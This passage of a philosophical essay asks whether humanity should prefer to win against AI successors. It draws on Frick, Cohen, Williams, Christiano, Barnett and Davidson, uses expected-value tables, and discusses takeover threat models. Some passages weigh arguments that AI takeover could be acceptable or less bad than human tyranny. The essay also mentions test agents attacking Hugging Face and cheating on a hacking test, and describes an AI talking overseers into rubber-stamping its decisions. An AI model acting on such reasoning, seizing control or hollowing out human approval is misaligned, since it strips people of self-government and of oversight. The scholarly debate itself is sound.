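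The list of capacities is a bigger problem for Frick's argument, because AIs might one day use language, weigh moral reasons, make art and remember history. If those capacities are what we cherish, they could continue without us. Frick also says that we have reason to keep humanity flourishing, not to see that it "grimly soldiers on." So his argument doesn't support winning whatever the consequences, and it might favour flourishing AIs over a few wretched human survivors.

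Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, accept something like this result. They hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings. If a slow disaster such as climate change threatened to kill everyone, they would therefore try to save some of that value by building humanoid robots to inherit it, but they want to prevent such a disaster first.

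Their claim about value draws on the philosopher Guy Kahane, who counts a thing as important to the extent that it contributes to the total value of its domain. If Earth has the only sentient life in the universe, then all of the universe's value is here, and humans probably account for most of it. That would make us enormously important even though we are tiny.

This kind of importance would also be fragile. If we created AIs whose lives contained 999 times as much value as ours, our share of all value would fall from 100% to 0.1%, although nothing about us had changed. Kahane's point gives us a powerful reason to resist AIs that feel nothing, since their victory could leave the universe without value, but it gives humans almost no special standing against AIs with good lives.

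Lavazza and Vilaça say that our heirs should be sentient *or* rational, which allows for heirs without consciousness. They suggest that such heirs could still preserve human knowledge for any aliens who visited. A library also preserves knowledge, but few people would think that a library had inherited their lives. Lavazza and Vilaça even describe a superintelligence that destroyed humanity as a possible "super-successor," since humans would have created and educated it. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother and went on to have descendants, but those descendants did little to make up for Abel's death.

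One can also doubt that the loss of civilisation could make extinction *wrong*. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four possible reasons: it would stop millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She applies contractualism, on which, roughly, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. On this view, only the last two reasons count, because only they give an actual person something to complain about. Scheffler's despair could count as a trauma, but the loss of something with final value could matter only through its effects on somebody.

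*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) sorts views on extinction into families. On an *equivalence view*, extinction is exactly as bad as the way it comes about. On a *further-loss view*, it is worse than that, because of what disappears or never comes to exist. People who hold either view would be horrified if AIs killed everyone, but only those who hold a further-loss view would see anything to regret if everyone peacefully and happily chose to have no children and left the world to AIs. A third family, the pro-extinctionists, would welcome humanity's absence, though they could still object to murder as a means.

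Contractualism is a theory of what people owe one another, and it may leave out other reasons for acting. If the last man alive burned every painting on Earth for fun, he would wrong nobody, but most of us would think he had done something bad. Contractualism is more plausible when it puts what people owe one another ahead of these other reasons. Even if humanity is valuable for its own sake, a government wouldn't be entitled to force women to have children so that humanity could last.

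### Keeping what already exists

G. A. Cohen, a Marxist political philosopher who defended a kind of conservatism, gives a more direct answer to the charge that AIs could do everything we do. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) argues for a bias toward keeping what is valuable even when something more valuable could replace it. If a museum curator agrees without regret to swap a fine statue for a slightly finer one, he valued the amount of beauty in the room rather than the statue itself.

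Cohen describes two ways to value a thing beyond the amount of value in it. You can value it as the particular thing it is, as an art lover values a statue, or because of its relation to you, as a widow values her ring. He adds more briefly that we should accept some things as given instead of trying to shape everything to our wishes. Applied to humanity, the first idea is a reason to keep this species with its actual history, the second is a reason for *us* in particular to keep it, and the third is a reason to be wary of redesigning minds from scratch.

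This repairs the weak point in Frick's argument, which is that if we cherish humanity only for its capacities, anything else with those capacities would be an adequate replacement. Someone who cherishes humanity as the particular thing it is would not accept an equally capable substitute, just as someone who had watched the Sphinx being destroyed would not accept a perfect copy.

The bias is not absolute, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* makes clear, but Cohen declined to say how strong it should be. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes him asking readers not to expect an account of its strength, and partly disagrees with him about this. The strength matters because, in the earlier example, AIs got twenty times as much wellbeing as a human from the same resources, so a bias that made existing things count 10 per cent extra would hardly slow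 the replacement.

But Cohen may not need a strong bias toward existing things if the future is rich enough for Shulman and Bostrom's division, which keeps humanity while barely reducing the total. Anyone with any such bias would accept that small a loss to keep an existing civilisation.

A critic will ask why it should matter which came first. If AIs already filled the Earth and somebody proposed replacing them with humans, Cohen's principle would favour the AIs. In *Conservatism, Temporal Bias, and Future Generations*, a 2015 lecture published by the University of Oxford, Scheffler compares his own conservatism with Cohen's and addresses the worry that such an attitude is an irrational bias about time. The attitude is at least familiar. A mother knows that if she had conceived a month later she would have had and loved a different child, and this gives her no reason to love her actual child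 less.

Cohen's principle would soon protect some AIs too. Once an AI is valuable in its own right, a conservative of his kind has a reason not to delete it merely because the next version is better. The principle also gives little guidance on who should govern, because a valuable thing can survive under someone else's care. But a conservative who valued human self-government as an existing practice would want to preserve that as well.

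### Which side you are on

Bernard Williams described the hardest case for human loyalty in his essay "The Human Prejudice," published posthumously in 2006. Wise, fair and benevolent aliens arrive, study us carefully and conclude that things would go better without us. Someone who found their reasoning sound might feel obliged to help them. Williams thought the only question left at that point was which side you were on.

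He thought that things matter *to* somebody, and that there is no cosmic standpoint from which anything is important or unimportant. We are the ones deciding what to do, but he was not claiming that humans are the most important beings in the universe. Finneron-Burns's reason for caring whether our species continues comes from this distinction between mattering to somebody and mattering from a cosmic standpoint.

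The philosopher Toby Handfield describes a similar conflict that does not involve aliens. He argues that the main reasons for prolonging our species are partial ones, which come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. Impartial reasons may also support prolonging it for a while, but he thinks they will eventually favour ending it. Our descendants could then face a tragic choice between duties to their own people and a duty to end the species.

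Superintelligent AIs could put us in the position Williams describes, except that we would have to judge an AI's benevolence from its behaviour, whereas Williams tells his readers that the aliens are wise and benevolent. An AI that wanted the planet for itself would have good reason to sound like those aliens. Anyone who heard such a verdict from an AI should therefore first suspect a fault in its training, and Williams's question matters only once they have ruled that out.

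Peter Singer and Julian Savulescu both compare loyalty to one's species with racism. A white supremacist could borrow Williams's argument. He could admit that there is no cosmic standpoint, deny that white people are better, and say that they are his side. If this doesn't justify his loyalty to white people, it is hard to see how it justifies our loyalty to humans. It doesn't help to point out that everyone judges from some standpoint, because that is true of the white supremacist too.

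Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher, answers with the example of the family. Parents can put their own children first without believing those children are superior, and almost nobody calls this bigotry. So favouring one's own is not wrong in itself, and the critic has to explain why loyalty to humanity is more like racism than like parenthood.

Years of shared life hold a family together and, more loosely, the communities and traditions that Scheffler describes. Sharing a race with millions of people involves no such relationship, and sharing a species might not either. Suppose genetic tests revealed that a tenth of the people in your town, including some of your friends and relatives, belonged to another species that had lived among us unnoticed for ten thousand years. It would be strange to stop being loyal to them. This suggests that people care more about a shared life than a shared genome.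 Loyalty based on a shared life is easier to defend against Singer and Savulescu, but it could also come to include AIs that had lived with us for long enough.

### How much loyalty allows

Racism is so terrible mostly because of what racists do to other people. Parents may buy their daughter piano lessons with money that could have helped a stranger's child, but they may not steal that child's piano. Partiality gives us more freedom to choose whom we benefit, but it does little to weaken other people's rights. If a storm knocked out most of a city's power, loyalty to humans could justify supplying the hospital before a data centre full of sentient AIs, but not keeping those AIs in misery for profit.

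People may resist AIs that are trying to kill them whether or not they are partial to their own species, because self-defence already justifies it. Partiality therefore matters more when nobody is attacking anyone, for instance when someone proposes that humans should have fewer children to leave room for happier AIs. A person who is allowed to favour her own species can accept that the AIs would have wonderful lives and still reject the proposal.

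Whether she *must* decline is less clear. Some ties do create duties, and a father who let his son starve to feed two strangers would have failed him. But our ties to eight billion people, nearly all of whom we will never meet, are much weaker. Citizenship may be a closer comparison than parenthood. A citizen usually has no duty to pursue her country's victory whatever the harm. She may argue publicly that it should make peace or even join a larger union, but she may not secretly help its enemy.

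On that model, an engineer who secretly helped an AI seize power would betray people who had trusted him, even if he believed the AI would rule better. A philosopher who published an argument for giving way to AI would not be betraying anyone. Nor would someone who exposed the abuse of sentient AIs, just as a German who hid Jewish neighbours from the Nazis was not a traitor, because loyalty to a group doesn't extend to its crimes. Heads of government and of AI companies probably owe more than private citizens do, because they make decisions on behalf of people who never agreed to be replaced. Their position is like that of a trustee, who can't give away a family's house just because the new owners would enjoy it more.

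AIs that are moral patients could have loyalties too. If humans may favour humans, it is hard to deny that AIs may favour AIs, within the same limits. Our partiality gives us a reason to want our side to do well, but it doesn't give AIs a reason to let us, or show an impartial judge who ought to win. Developers could try to build AIs that are loyal to humans instead, but we can't use our own loyalty to humans to decide whether that would be fair.

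### What people think about extinction

Parfit, the philosopher whose work started much of this debate, asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and third was far greater than the difference between the first and second, because only the third destroys the whole future. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested a version of this comparison in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), a series of studies with about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States.

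In their middle outcome, 80 per cent of humanity died instead of 99. Participants ranked the three outcomes, and those who ranked extinction worst then said whether the larger gap was between no catastrophe and the loss of 80 per cent or between that loss and extinction. In the British sample, only about 23 per cent chose the second gap, which counted as finding extinction *uniquely* bad.

Most of the others may have been comparing only the number of deaths. In a population of 8 billion, the first step kills 6.4 billion people and the second kills another 1.6 billion, so anyone who looks only at deaths should find the first gap four times as large. The other versions of the question fit this explanation. The share who found extinction uniquely bad rose to about 47 per cent when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, and to about 44 per cent when the victims were zebras.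 It also rose when the researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences. It reached about 77 per cent when they said that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future that was better than today in every conceivable way.

Judgements that can move from 23 to 77 per cent after a few extra sentences are weak evidence for any theory of value. They do suggest that ordinary people are not firmly committed to an equivalence view, since many see a further loss in extinction once something draws their attention away from the deaths. But the experiments can't show which loss they have in mind. Someone who regrets a missed utopia might be content with a utopia of AIs, while someone who shares Frick's or Williams's outlook would not. A researcher could separate these views by adding an outcome in which humans die out and happy AIs inherit the Earth.

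Polls about AI tend not to ask whether AIs should succeed us. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, published a survey of 2,000 American adults. In it, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. That is a judgement about danger, and a person could make it out of fear for her own life without objecting to AIs taking over peacefully in three hundred years. A devoted successionist could also give that answer if he doubted that the AIs now in development deserve to succeed us.

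How much such findings could matter depends on the argument. Scheffler's conjecture is partly a prediction about how people would feel, so evidence about their feelings bears on it directly. But survey answers about an imaginary catastrophe are a poor guide to how people would feel in a real one. Frick and Cohen make claims about what is worth cherishing, and a majority could be wrong about that. The argument from partiality relies partly on the attachments people actually have. If most people felt no particular bond with humanity, each of them could still answer Williams's question, but the answer might not be the one he hoped for.

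## How good the future would be under AI control and under human control

Someone who cares only about how good the future is, whoever lives in it, should want humans to win a contest with AI only if the future would be better under human control. She should clearly want to stop an asteroid that would kill everyone, because it would leave no civilisation behind. But AIs that defeated humanity would probably build their own civilisation, and she would have to compare it with ours.

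### The difference between two expected values

Let an empty universe be worth 0 and the best future anyone could realistically bring about be worth 100. A future with more suffering than happiness is worth less than 0. If *E*ₕ is the expected value of the future under human control and *E*ₐ is its expected value under AI control, a human victory is better than an AI victory by

*D* = *E*ₕ − *E*ₐ.

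An action that raises humanity's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, and lowers the AIs' chance by the same amount, is worth 0.1 · *D*. If *D* is large, that may justify great sacrifices. If *D* is near zero, the person who cares only about the total has little reason to take part, and if it is negative, she should hope that humans lose.

Each expected value can be split in two. Let *p* be the chance that whoever has control tries to make the future as good as possible and succeeds, which is worth 100. Otherwise they pursue something else, and the future is worth *b*, the value that arises as a by-product. Then

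*E* = 100*p* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

The numbers in the table are invented. In the first row, humans have a fair chance of working out what is good and acting on it, while nearly all AIs have worthless goals. In the second, both humans and AIs mostly use their resources for things other than doing good. In the third, a human victory leaves a few selfish people in charge, while AIs have learned a good deal of morality from human writing.

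| Assumptions | Human *p* | Human *b* | *E*ₕ | AI *p* | AI *b* | *E*ₐ | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring humans | 30% | 2 | 31.4 | 2% | 0 | 2.0 | +29.4 |
| Near zero | 5% | 2 | 6.9 | 4% | 3 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Favouring AIs | 3% | 1 | 4.0 | 15% | 4 | 18.4 | −14.4 |

Suffering could greatly change these results. An AI that didn't care about suffering might build vast numbers of worker minds that feel pain, because pain is an efficient way to control behaviour. If that lowered the AI by-product value in the second row from 3 to −10, *E*ₐ would fall to −5.6 and *D* would rise from zero to 12.5.

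### Whether a cleverer AI would have better goals

One reason to expect a high *E*ₐ is that a superintelligence might be too clever to want anything stupid or cruel. The standard reply is that almost any level of intelligence could serve almost any goal, which Bostrom calls the *orthogonality thesis*. A chess program, for instance, has one part that works out where each move leads and another that scores the resulting positions. If a programmer reverses the scores, the program will try to lose, but it will work out where moves lead just as well as before.

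Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that AI could kill everyone, argues that learning might improve an AI's beliefs but not its goals. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes him on this in *An even deeper atheism*. An AI with a false belief makes wrong predictions, and it corrects the belief when it sees what happens. Nothing similar corrects a bad goal, so an AI may behave well in every test its developers run and still want something terrible in situations they never tested.

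The thesis shows that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee good goals, but it doesn't show that bad goals are likely. Developers train an AI on human writing and reward it for behaviour they like, so its goals aren't chosen at random from all the possible ones. To estimate *p* for AIs, we therefore need some idea of what this training produces and how much it matters if the result is slightly wrong.

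### How much a near miss would lose

Yudkowsky claims that a future not shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth." Human values have many parts, and he thinks that losing one of several could ruin the future. People who never got bored might replay the same perfect experience forever, and people who didn't care at all about contact with reality might spend their lives in machines that feed them pleasant illusions. If consciousness were lost, a civilisation could seem to flourish while nobody in it felt anything.

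Carlsmith thinks the best candidate for a general argument behind these examples is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people aim at it. Suppose a teacher grades essays by length. In her class the longer essays may well be better, because pupils who know more write more. But if she could choose from every possible text, the longest would almost certainly be gibberish. Likewise, a slightly wrong measure of value may match the right one in ordinary life but diverge from it when applied to all the futures a superintelligence could create. The future that scores highest on the wrong measure might then be no better, by the right one, than a random arrangement of matter.

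There are good reasons to doubt that every near miss would be so bad. The researcher Katja Grace points out that Yudkowsky's examples are rather special ways of being slightly wrong, because each removes a whole ingredient of a good life. An AI that cared a little less than we do about avoiding boredom might create a perfectly good future. Carlsmith adds that someone would need to say much more about when and why the two measures diverge. The argument also assumes an AI that pursues its measure to the extreme. An AI that wanted several things in moderation might never get near the futures where the measures diverge.

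In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson of the think tank Forethought also doubts that AIs will want anything very alien. He says that the world divides naturally into broad concepts that both people and AIs pick up, so AIs will probably care about things we can recognise. He admits that a superintelligence might discover facts that changed its values beyond recognition. A thousand years ago, many people would have said that only God was good, and the growth of science led many of their descendants to abandon that view. But he says that new discoveries could also transform the values of humans who stay in control.

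### Christiano's good successors

Years before his lectures on takeover, Christiano called an unaligned AI a *good successor* if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. A good successor must therefore produce a future worth more than 90 per cent of the one an aligned AI would produce. He guessed that unaligned AIs would on average recover about 25 per cent of the value lost by failing to align them, and said that more thought could move this figure to zero or above 90 per cent. If human control means control with aligned AI, his guess makes *D* three-quarters of *E*ₕ.

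He thinks many people are too hopeful because they picture AIs as children. He says it would be just as accurate to compare them to companies, and to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading across the universe and maximising something like profit. He also distinguishes an AI whose welfare matters from one that wants good things. The two are easy to confuse, but an AI can deserve protection from cruelty and still be a terrible choice to run the galaxy. Companies will also be able to make AIs that seem lovable, and people who point out the danger could look heartless.

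But Christiano doesn't think every unaligned AI would be a bad successor. He offers a thought experiment, which he admits is wildly impractical. Suppose we simulate evolution on a computer until it produces a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, then show its members the real world and let them take over. If every civilisation in the universe did this, each would give up its own world, get another inside somebody else's simulation, and avoid the risk of building a lethal AI. Selfish civilisations could cheat by taking a new world without giving up their own, so we would first test whether the simulated people would make the same offer to others.

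If the thought experiment works, an AI could be a good successor without being aligned with us. One could reply that the simulated people would be good successors only because their values had turned out much like ours, and that the fragility of values therefore matters as much as Yudkowsky says. Companies don't build AIs by replaying evolution, so the example does little to raise *p* for the systems they are likely to build. Christiano would still prefer an aligned AI to one that was probably a good successor, because with an aligned AI people could keep thinking before deciding anything irreversible.

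### Barnett's case that unaligned AIs would do about as well

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) that the value of *D* is quite unclear, and plausibly close to zero, for a total utilitarian, who wants as much wellbeing as possible, whoever has it. An AI's wishes count for a utilitarian even if they differ from ours. A person's wish for a luxury watch isn't obviously nobler than an AI's wish for a paperclip, and either might enjoy getting what they want. This argument assumes that AIs have experiences, or that satisfying their wishes counts even if they don't.

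Barnett then questions whether humans would do much better. Few people are total utilitarians, and most have no strong desire to fill the universe with happy beings. When people create large numbers of conscious creatures, they usually do so for food. Many also want to leave nature as it is, although a utilitarian might prefer to cover some of it with data centres full of happy AIs. AIs trained on human writing will probably pick up human ideas about what is valuable, so they may be about as utilitarian as we are, or more so.

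He also expects that if people solve alignment, they will spend most of their new wealth on themselves and their families. The number of conscious minds would then depend mainly on whether such minds were the cheapest way to produce what people wanted to buy. The same would be true if AIs were the customers, so Barnett sees little reason to expect more happiness under human control. (He supports alignment for another reason, which is that it would be good for people now alive.)

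The main objection, which a commenter raised in the discussion of *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, is that most of the value in the future won't come from economic production. It will come from people or AIs who set out to do good. A short calculation shows when this would be true. Suppose a civilisation devotes a share *s* of its resources to doing good, and that each unit used this way creates *e* times as much value as a unit used for ordinary consumption. If consumption creates one point per unit, the average value of a unit is

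*s* · *e* + (1 − *s*).

Suppose humans devote 1 per cent of their resources to doing good and AIs devote 0.1 per cent. If deliberate effort is 1,000 times as efficient as ordinary consumption at creating value, the human future is worth about 11 points per unit of resources and the AI future about 2. If it is only 10 times as efficient, the figures are 1.09 and 1.01, so it hardly matters who wins. A large multiplier is plausible, because ordinary consumption aims at the buyer's own satisfaction and may create very little of it, while someone trying to produce wellbeing could design the happiest minds that physics allows. Barnett's argument about consumption is therefore weaker than his argument that AIs might share human moral ideas. If AIs devoted the same share of their resources to doing good as humans do, the human future would have no advantage, however efficient that effort was.

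### If reasoning leads to the same morality

*Moral realists* think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes about them. If they are right, a superintelligence might discover moral truths as it discovers truths of physics, and then act on them. That would raise *E*ₐ a great deal, but only if moral truths exist, the AI finds them, and it cares about them. If the chances of these are 50, 60 and 30 per cent, each given the ones before, the chance of all three is 9 per cent.

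The third step may be the hardest. A person can know that a lie is wrong and tell it anyway, and a psychopath may understand what other people call cruel and not care. *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) raises the further possibility that the correct moral view is too strange to motivate anyone who finds it, in which case a human might be as unmoved by it as an AI.

Humans can reason too, and could use AI advisers, so convergence would also raise *E*ₕ. Suppose there is a chance *c* that whoever wins will find the moral truth and create the best future. If that happens, it makes no difference who wins, so the expected difference shrinks from *D* to (1 − *c*) · *D*. With *c* at 9 per cent, the first row's 29.4 falls to about 26.8. The chance of convergence can thus make a human victory less important, but it can't make an AI victory better than a human one unless AIs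 are more likely than humans to find the truth or act on it. Perhaps they are, since a superintelligence would be better at reasoning and might have less self-interest to overcome.

If there are no moral truths, there is less reason to expect agreement. Two people can each reason their way to perfectly consistent values and still want different things. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that minds with different starting points would all arrive at the very specific values that a great future may need. Anyone who estimates *D* then has to judge both futures by her own values, or by the ones she would have after reflection, which favors the side whose values are closer to those.

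*Matthew Barnett's Shortform* argues that preferring human values to those of AIs is largely arbitrary from an impartial point of view. Barnett would give unaligned AIs some control over the future, as he would give some to children who didn't share his exact values. But if there are no moral truths, an impartial concern for wellbeing is itself just one of the values that some people hold. A utilitarian who wants that concern to shape the future then has the same reason as anyone else to ask whether humans or AIs are more likely to share it.

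### Why trust other humans

Fragility of value is usually an argument for keeping humans in control, but Carlsmith asks how many humans have values that would lead to a good future. Some of his friends would be happy for people to live in machines that supply perfect illusions, or to repeat the best experience forever, both of which Yudkowsky gives as examples of a ruined future. Classical and negative utilitarians agree about nearly everything in daily life, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians, who care only about preventing suffering, might prefer it empty.

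People are also partial to themselves, so each wants good things for a different person. Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares expects AI minds to be messy, with goals that could end up almost anywhere once the AIs try to make them consistent. Carlsmith observes that human minds seem rather like that too.

Humans do have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, which AIs lack. But Carlsmith describes the idea that these similarities are enough to make people agree after careful thought as a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis." Without that hypothesis, someone who takes the fragility of value seriously enough will end up trusting only herself, and perhaps only her present self, since a book she reads tomorrow might change her mind.

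The puzzle is weaker if values differ by degrees. Suppose that when a ruler's values are at distance *d* from yours, the future they create is worth e^(−*kd*) times as much to you as the best future, where *k* measures how fragile value is. Suppose also that other humans are at distance 1 and AIs are at distance 3.

| Fragility (*k*) | Value under another human | Value under an AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
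| 0.1 | 90% | 74% | 16 points |
| 1 | 37% | 5% | 32 points |
| 5 | 0.7% | Almost 0 | 0.7 points |

In this model, the case for human control is strongest when value is moderately fragile. If value is very robust, AIs do nearly as well as people, and if it is extremely fragile, nearly everyone does badly. If Yudkowsky is right that tiny errors destroy everything, the case for a human victory would be weaker, unless humans converge much more than AIs do.

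Carlsmith doesn't accept the extreme version. He thinks a great many humans would do far better than an AI that turned everything into paperclips. He also suspects the question is a bad one to focus on, because it involves imagining someone becoming a superintelligent dictator and rearranging every galaxy. Laws, rivals and institutions stop anyone from getting such power, so people have never had to find out what their neighbours would do with it. This suggests estimating *E*ₕ for a world in which many people check one another's power, and treating rule by a few people separately. But a balance of power isn't enough by itself. Carlsmith says that if agents who don't care about you hold all the power, they will probably treat you badly even if they never fight among themselves.

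### How surviving humans could miss most of what is possible

Even widely shared human control could produce a future far below 100. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defines the best feasible future as one that goes better than 99.99 per cent of the ways things could go. It calls a future *near-best* if it has at least 90 per cent of that value and *mostly great* if it has at least 50 per cent. It measures a future's value by comparing it with gambles. If you would prefer a coin flip between the near-best future and early extinction to a guarantee of future *F*, then *F* is less than half as good as the near-best future.

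Moorhouse and MacAskill then describe a "common-sense utopia." A hundred billion people live happily on Earth and beyond, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and neither animals nor digital beings suffer much. Most people would be delighted with this, but Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that it could still miss out on nearly all the value the future could have. If more good lives make a better world, filling a galaxy with them could be worth billions of times as much as staying in one solar system.

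Other mistakes could be just as hard to notice. People might own digital beings as they own software today. Or digital beings might outvote humans, which would be a disaster if human values are distinctively important. A civilisation that valued only pleasure might replace rich lives with blissful machines that had no friends and learned nothing. But if pleasure is all that matters, a civilisation that refused to build such machines would waste most of its resources.

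Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the value of a future as a product of many factors, so that one serious mistake can spoil it. With ten factors, a civilisation that scores 80 per cent on each gets 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent of the possible value. It would need to score about 93 per cent on each to reach half. History gives this view some support. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or other terrible wrongs, which often seemed normal at the time. Today's farms keep tens of billions of animals in misery every year.

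*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that multiplying factors between zero and one can never produce a negative result, although people could easily create a future that was worse than nothing. Counting such futures lowers the human term further. On the other side, many people would refuse to trade a common-sense utopia for a 60 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction. By Moorhouse and MacAskill's own measure, these people value that utopia at more than 60 per cent of the near-best future. They might refuse because they dread the deaths of people now alive, but someone who cares only about total value can't give those deaths much weight when trillions of later lives are at stake. Moorhouse also warns, in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, against picturing a future as barren because it has only a tiny fraction of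 the best possible value.

If great futures are this hard to reach, *E*ₕ may be small, but that doesn't make *D* negative, because AIs would have to hit the same narrow target. If neither side is likely to aim at it, both terms shrink and *D* moves toward zero. But if humans are even a few percentage points more likely than AIs to aim at it, that advantage could outweigh everything else in the comparison.

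### A few human rulers or an AI

AI could let a very small group take over a country or the world, because they would no longer need soldiers and officials who might refuse to obey. Davidson compares such a takeover with one by AI. He starts by claiming that the average AI will meet human moral standards better than the average person. Evolution often rewarded our ancestors for selfishness and cruelty, while AI companies try to reward only good behaviour and can watch their systems much more closely than any parent can watch a child.

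Davidson compares the AIs that would seize power with the humans who would, rather than comparing averages, because most AIs and most people would never do it. This can reverse the result, since the values of future AIs are much more uncertain. Suppose human values follow a bell curve with an average score of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, AI values follow one with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 30, and only those scoring below 30 seize power. The humans who seize power then score about 26 on average and the AIs about 14, even though the average AI has better values than the average human.

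Davidson thinks this overstates the problem with AIs. Whether an AI seizes power depends mostly on whether it respects laws and accepts correction, and less on what it would do with the galaxies afterwards. Developers might make an AI kind even if they fail to make it obedient. For example, an AI that overthrew a government to end poverty would be breaking the law, but it might still rule well.

Selection also counts against the humans, because people who grab absolute power are probably more narcissistic and ruthless than most. Some enjoy cruelty or want revenge, which Davidson considers less likely in an AI. They might behave better once they were safe and had everything they wanted. But they might make more disastrous blunders than a superintelligence would, unless they took its advice. Davidson is "honestly leaning towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover," though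 he calls his work a rough research note. A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalls that various people had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation.

Even if Davidson is right, he has compared AI rule with only one bad kind of human rule. To estimate *E*ₕ, one also needs the chance that a human victory would lead to rule by a few. If broad human control is worth 31.4, as in the first row of the table, and rule by a few is worth 4.0, as in the third, an even chance of each makes *E*ₕ 17.7. That is slightly below the estimate for AIs in the third row and far above the one in the first. So the danger of human tyranny can make AI control the better prospect only for someone who is already fairly optimistic about AIs.

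Davidson's optimism rests partly on the models of early 2025, which he describes as kind, honest and cooperative. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents is evidence against this optimism, though Davidson had anticipated something like it. He warned that future training would consist largely of automated tasks that reward success, which might give AIs a strong desire to solve hard problems and use resources well, but much less kindness. AIs driven mainly by those desires might waste most of the universe on projects of little value.

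Both observations are weak evidence of how AIs would behave if they controlled the future. A model that is polite to its users has little power, and its behavior may depend on the fact that people can replace it. Cheating on a hacking test doesn't show what a model would do with a galaxy. Later systems will also be trained differently. The AIs that took over would be an unusual group, mostly ones whose training had failed in some way, so even perfect knowledge of how today's models usually behave would leave *E*ₐ very uncertain.

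## Whether humans should keep governing if AI would govern better

Suppose everyone knew that an AI government would be kind, honest and far more competent than any human one. People would live longer and better under it, and they would lose only self-government. Whether they should accept it then depends on how much self-government is worth.

*Co získáme a o co přijdeme, když se dobrovolně vzdáme kontroly*, an article in the Czech magazine Respekt about giving up control voluntarily, offers a thought experiment. Americans can press a red button that makes China so powerful that Americans barely understand what happens in its economy and laboratories. In return they get new medicines, cheap energy, more wealth than ever and perhaps no need to work, but they can never regain their old position. Some people would refuse out of rivalry with China, or for fear that the benefits would stop. Neither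 reason applies to an AI that everyone knows to be benevolent. However, Americans would seem to keep their own elections after pressing the button, and people governed by an AI might not keep theirs.

### Delegating a task and ceding authority

A programmer who lets an AI write her code and accepts nearly everything it suggests has delegated a task, but she chose the project and can still close the program. She would cede authority if the AI chose her projects or if she could no longer overrule it.

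People hand over *trust* to an AI when it could ruin them if it wanted to, and *decisions* when it chooses for them. If an AI runs a hospital's drug pumps but doctors set every dose, it could kill the patients, but it decides nothing about their treatment. Handing over decisions requires a separate kind of confidence, that the AI will make choices people want. A charity's board might hire a director who would never lie to it or resist dismissal, and still find that her taste for risk led the charity in a direction the board never wanted.

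People can formally approve a decision without having made it. Suppose a committee must approve everything a superintelligence does. In the first year the members object twenty times, and each time the AI explains why the objection is mistaken until they agree. By the third year they approve everything without reading it, so they have ceded their authority in practice even though they still hold it in law. Someone can therefore promise to keep a "human in the loop" while planning to hand control to AI.

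### The state as a service provider

In October 2026 Scott Alexander defended handing control to aligned AIs on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He calls successionism very bad, but finds it plausible that aligned AIs in positions of control would serve human interests well. He says that on the liberal view the state is a kind of service provider, supplying order, coordination and redistribution to help individuals reach their goals. If robots collected rubbish better than people do, we would let them, and he sees no reason to treat legislators or presidents differently. He suspects that the idea seems strange mainly to people who think like nationalists and want one of their own in charge.

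Rubbish collection is an easy case because everyone wants the rubbish gone. Legislators decide questions on which people want different things, such as how much the old should pay for other people's schools or when abortion is legal. A rubbish collector's customer can also give it orders and switch to another supplier. Comparing government to rubbish collection therefore supports automating the civil service more than automating parliament. Alexander describes five arrangements that differ in how much people still decide.

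Alexander calls the weakest *Kemalist AI*. He would make AI soldiers loyal to democracy itself. Would-be tyrants fail today because they need workers and soldiers, many of whom believe in democracy. Once AIs do both jobs, a president could stage a coup whenever he liked. If the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff also had to approve military orders, they could join him and divide the world among themselves. Voters could approve each order themselves with private digital keys, but Alexander doubts that anyone will set this up.

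He worries that the defenders of freedom have to win every time, because a dictator has to win only once. If the chance of a successful coup is 1 per cent a year, democracy has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and a 0.004 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. AI guardians improve these odds only if they are more reliable than human soldiers, and they might fail together. If ten officers each have an 80 per cent chance of obeying an illegal order and decide independently, all ten obey about 11 per cent of the time. Ten copies of one AI would probably decide alike, so all ten would obey 80 per cent of the time.

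Another danger is that AI soldiers loyal to democracy would have to judge when an elected leader had stopped being democratic. The name brings to mind Turkey, where the army saw itself as the guardian of the secular republic Kemal Atatürk had founded and overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980.

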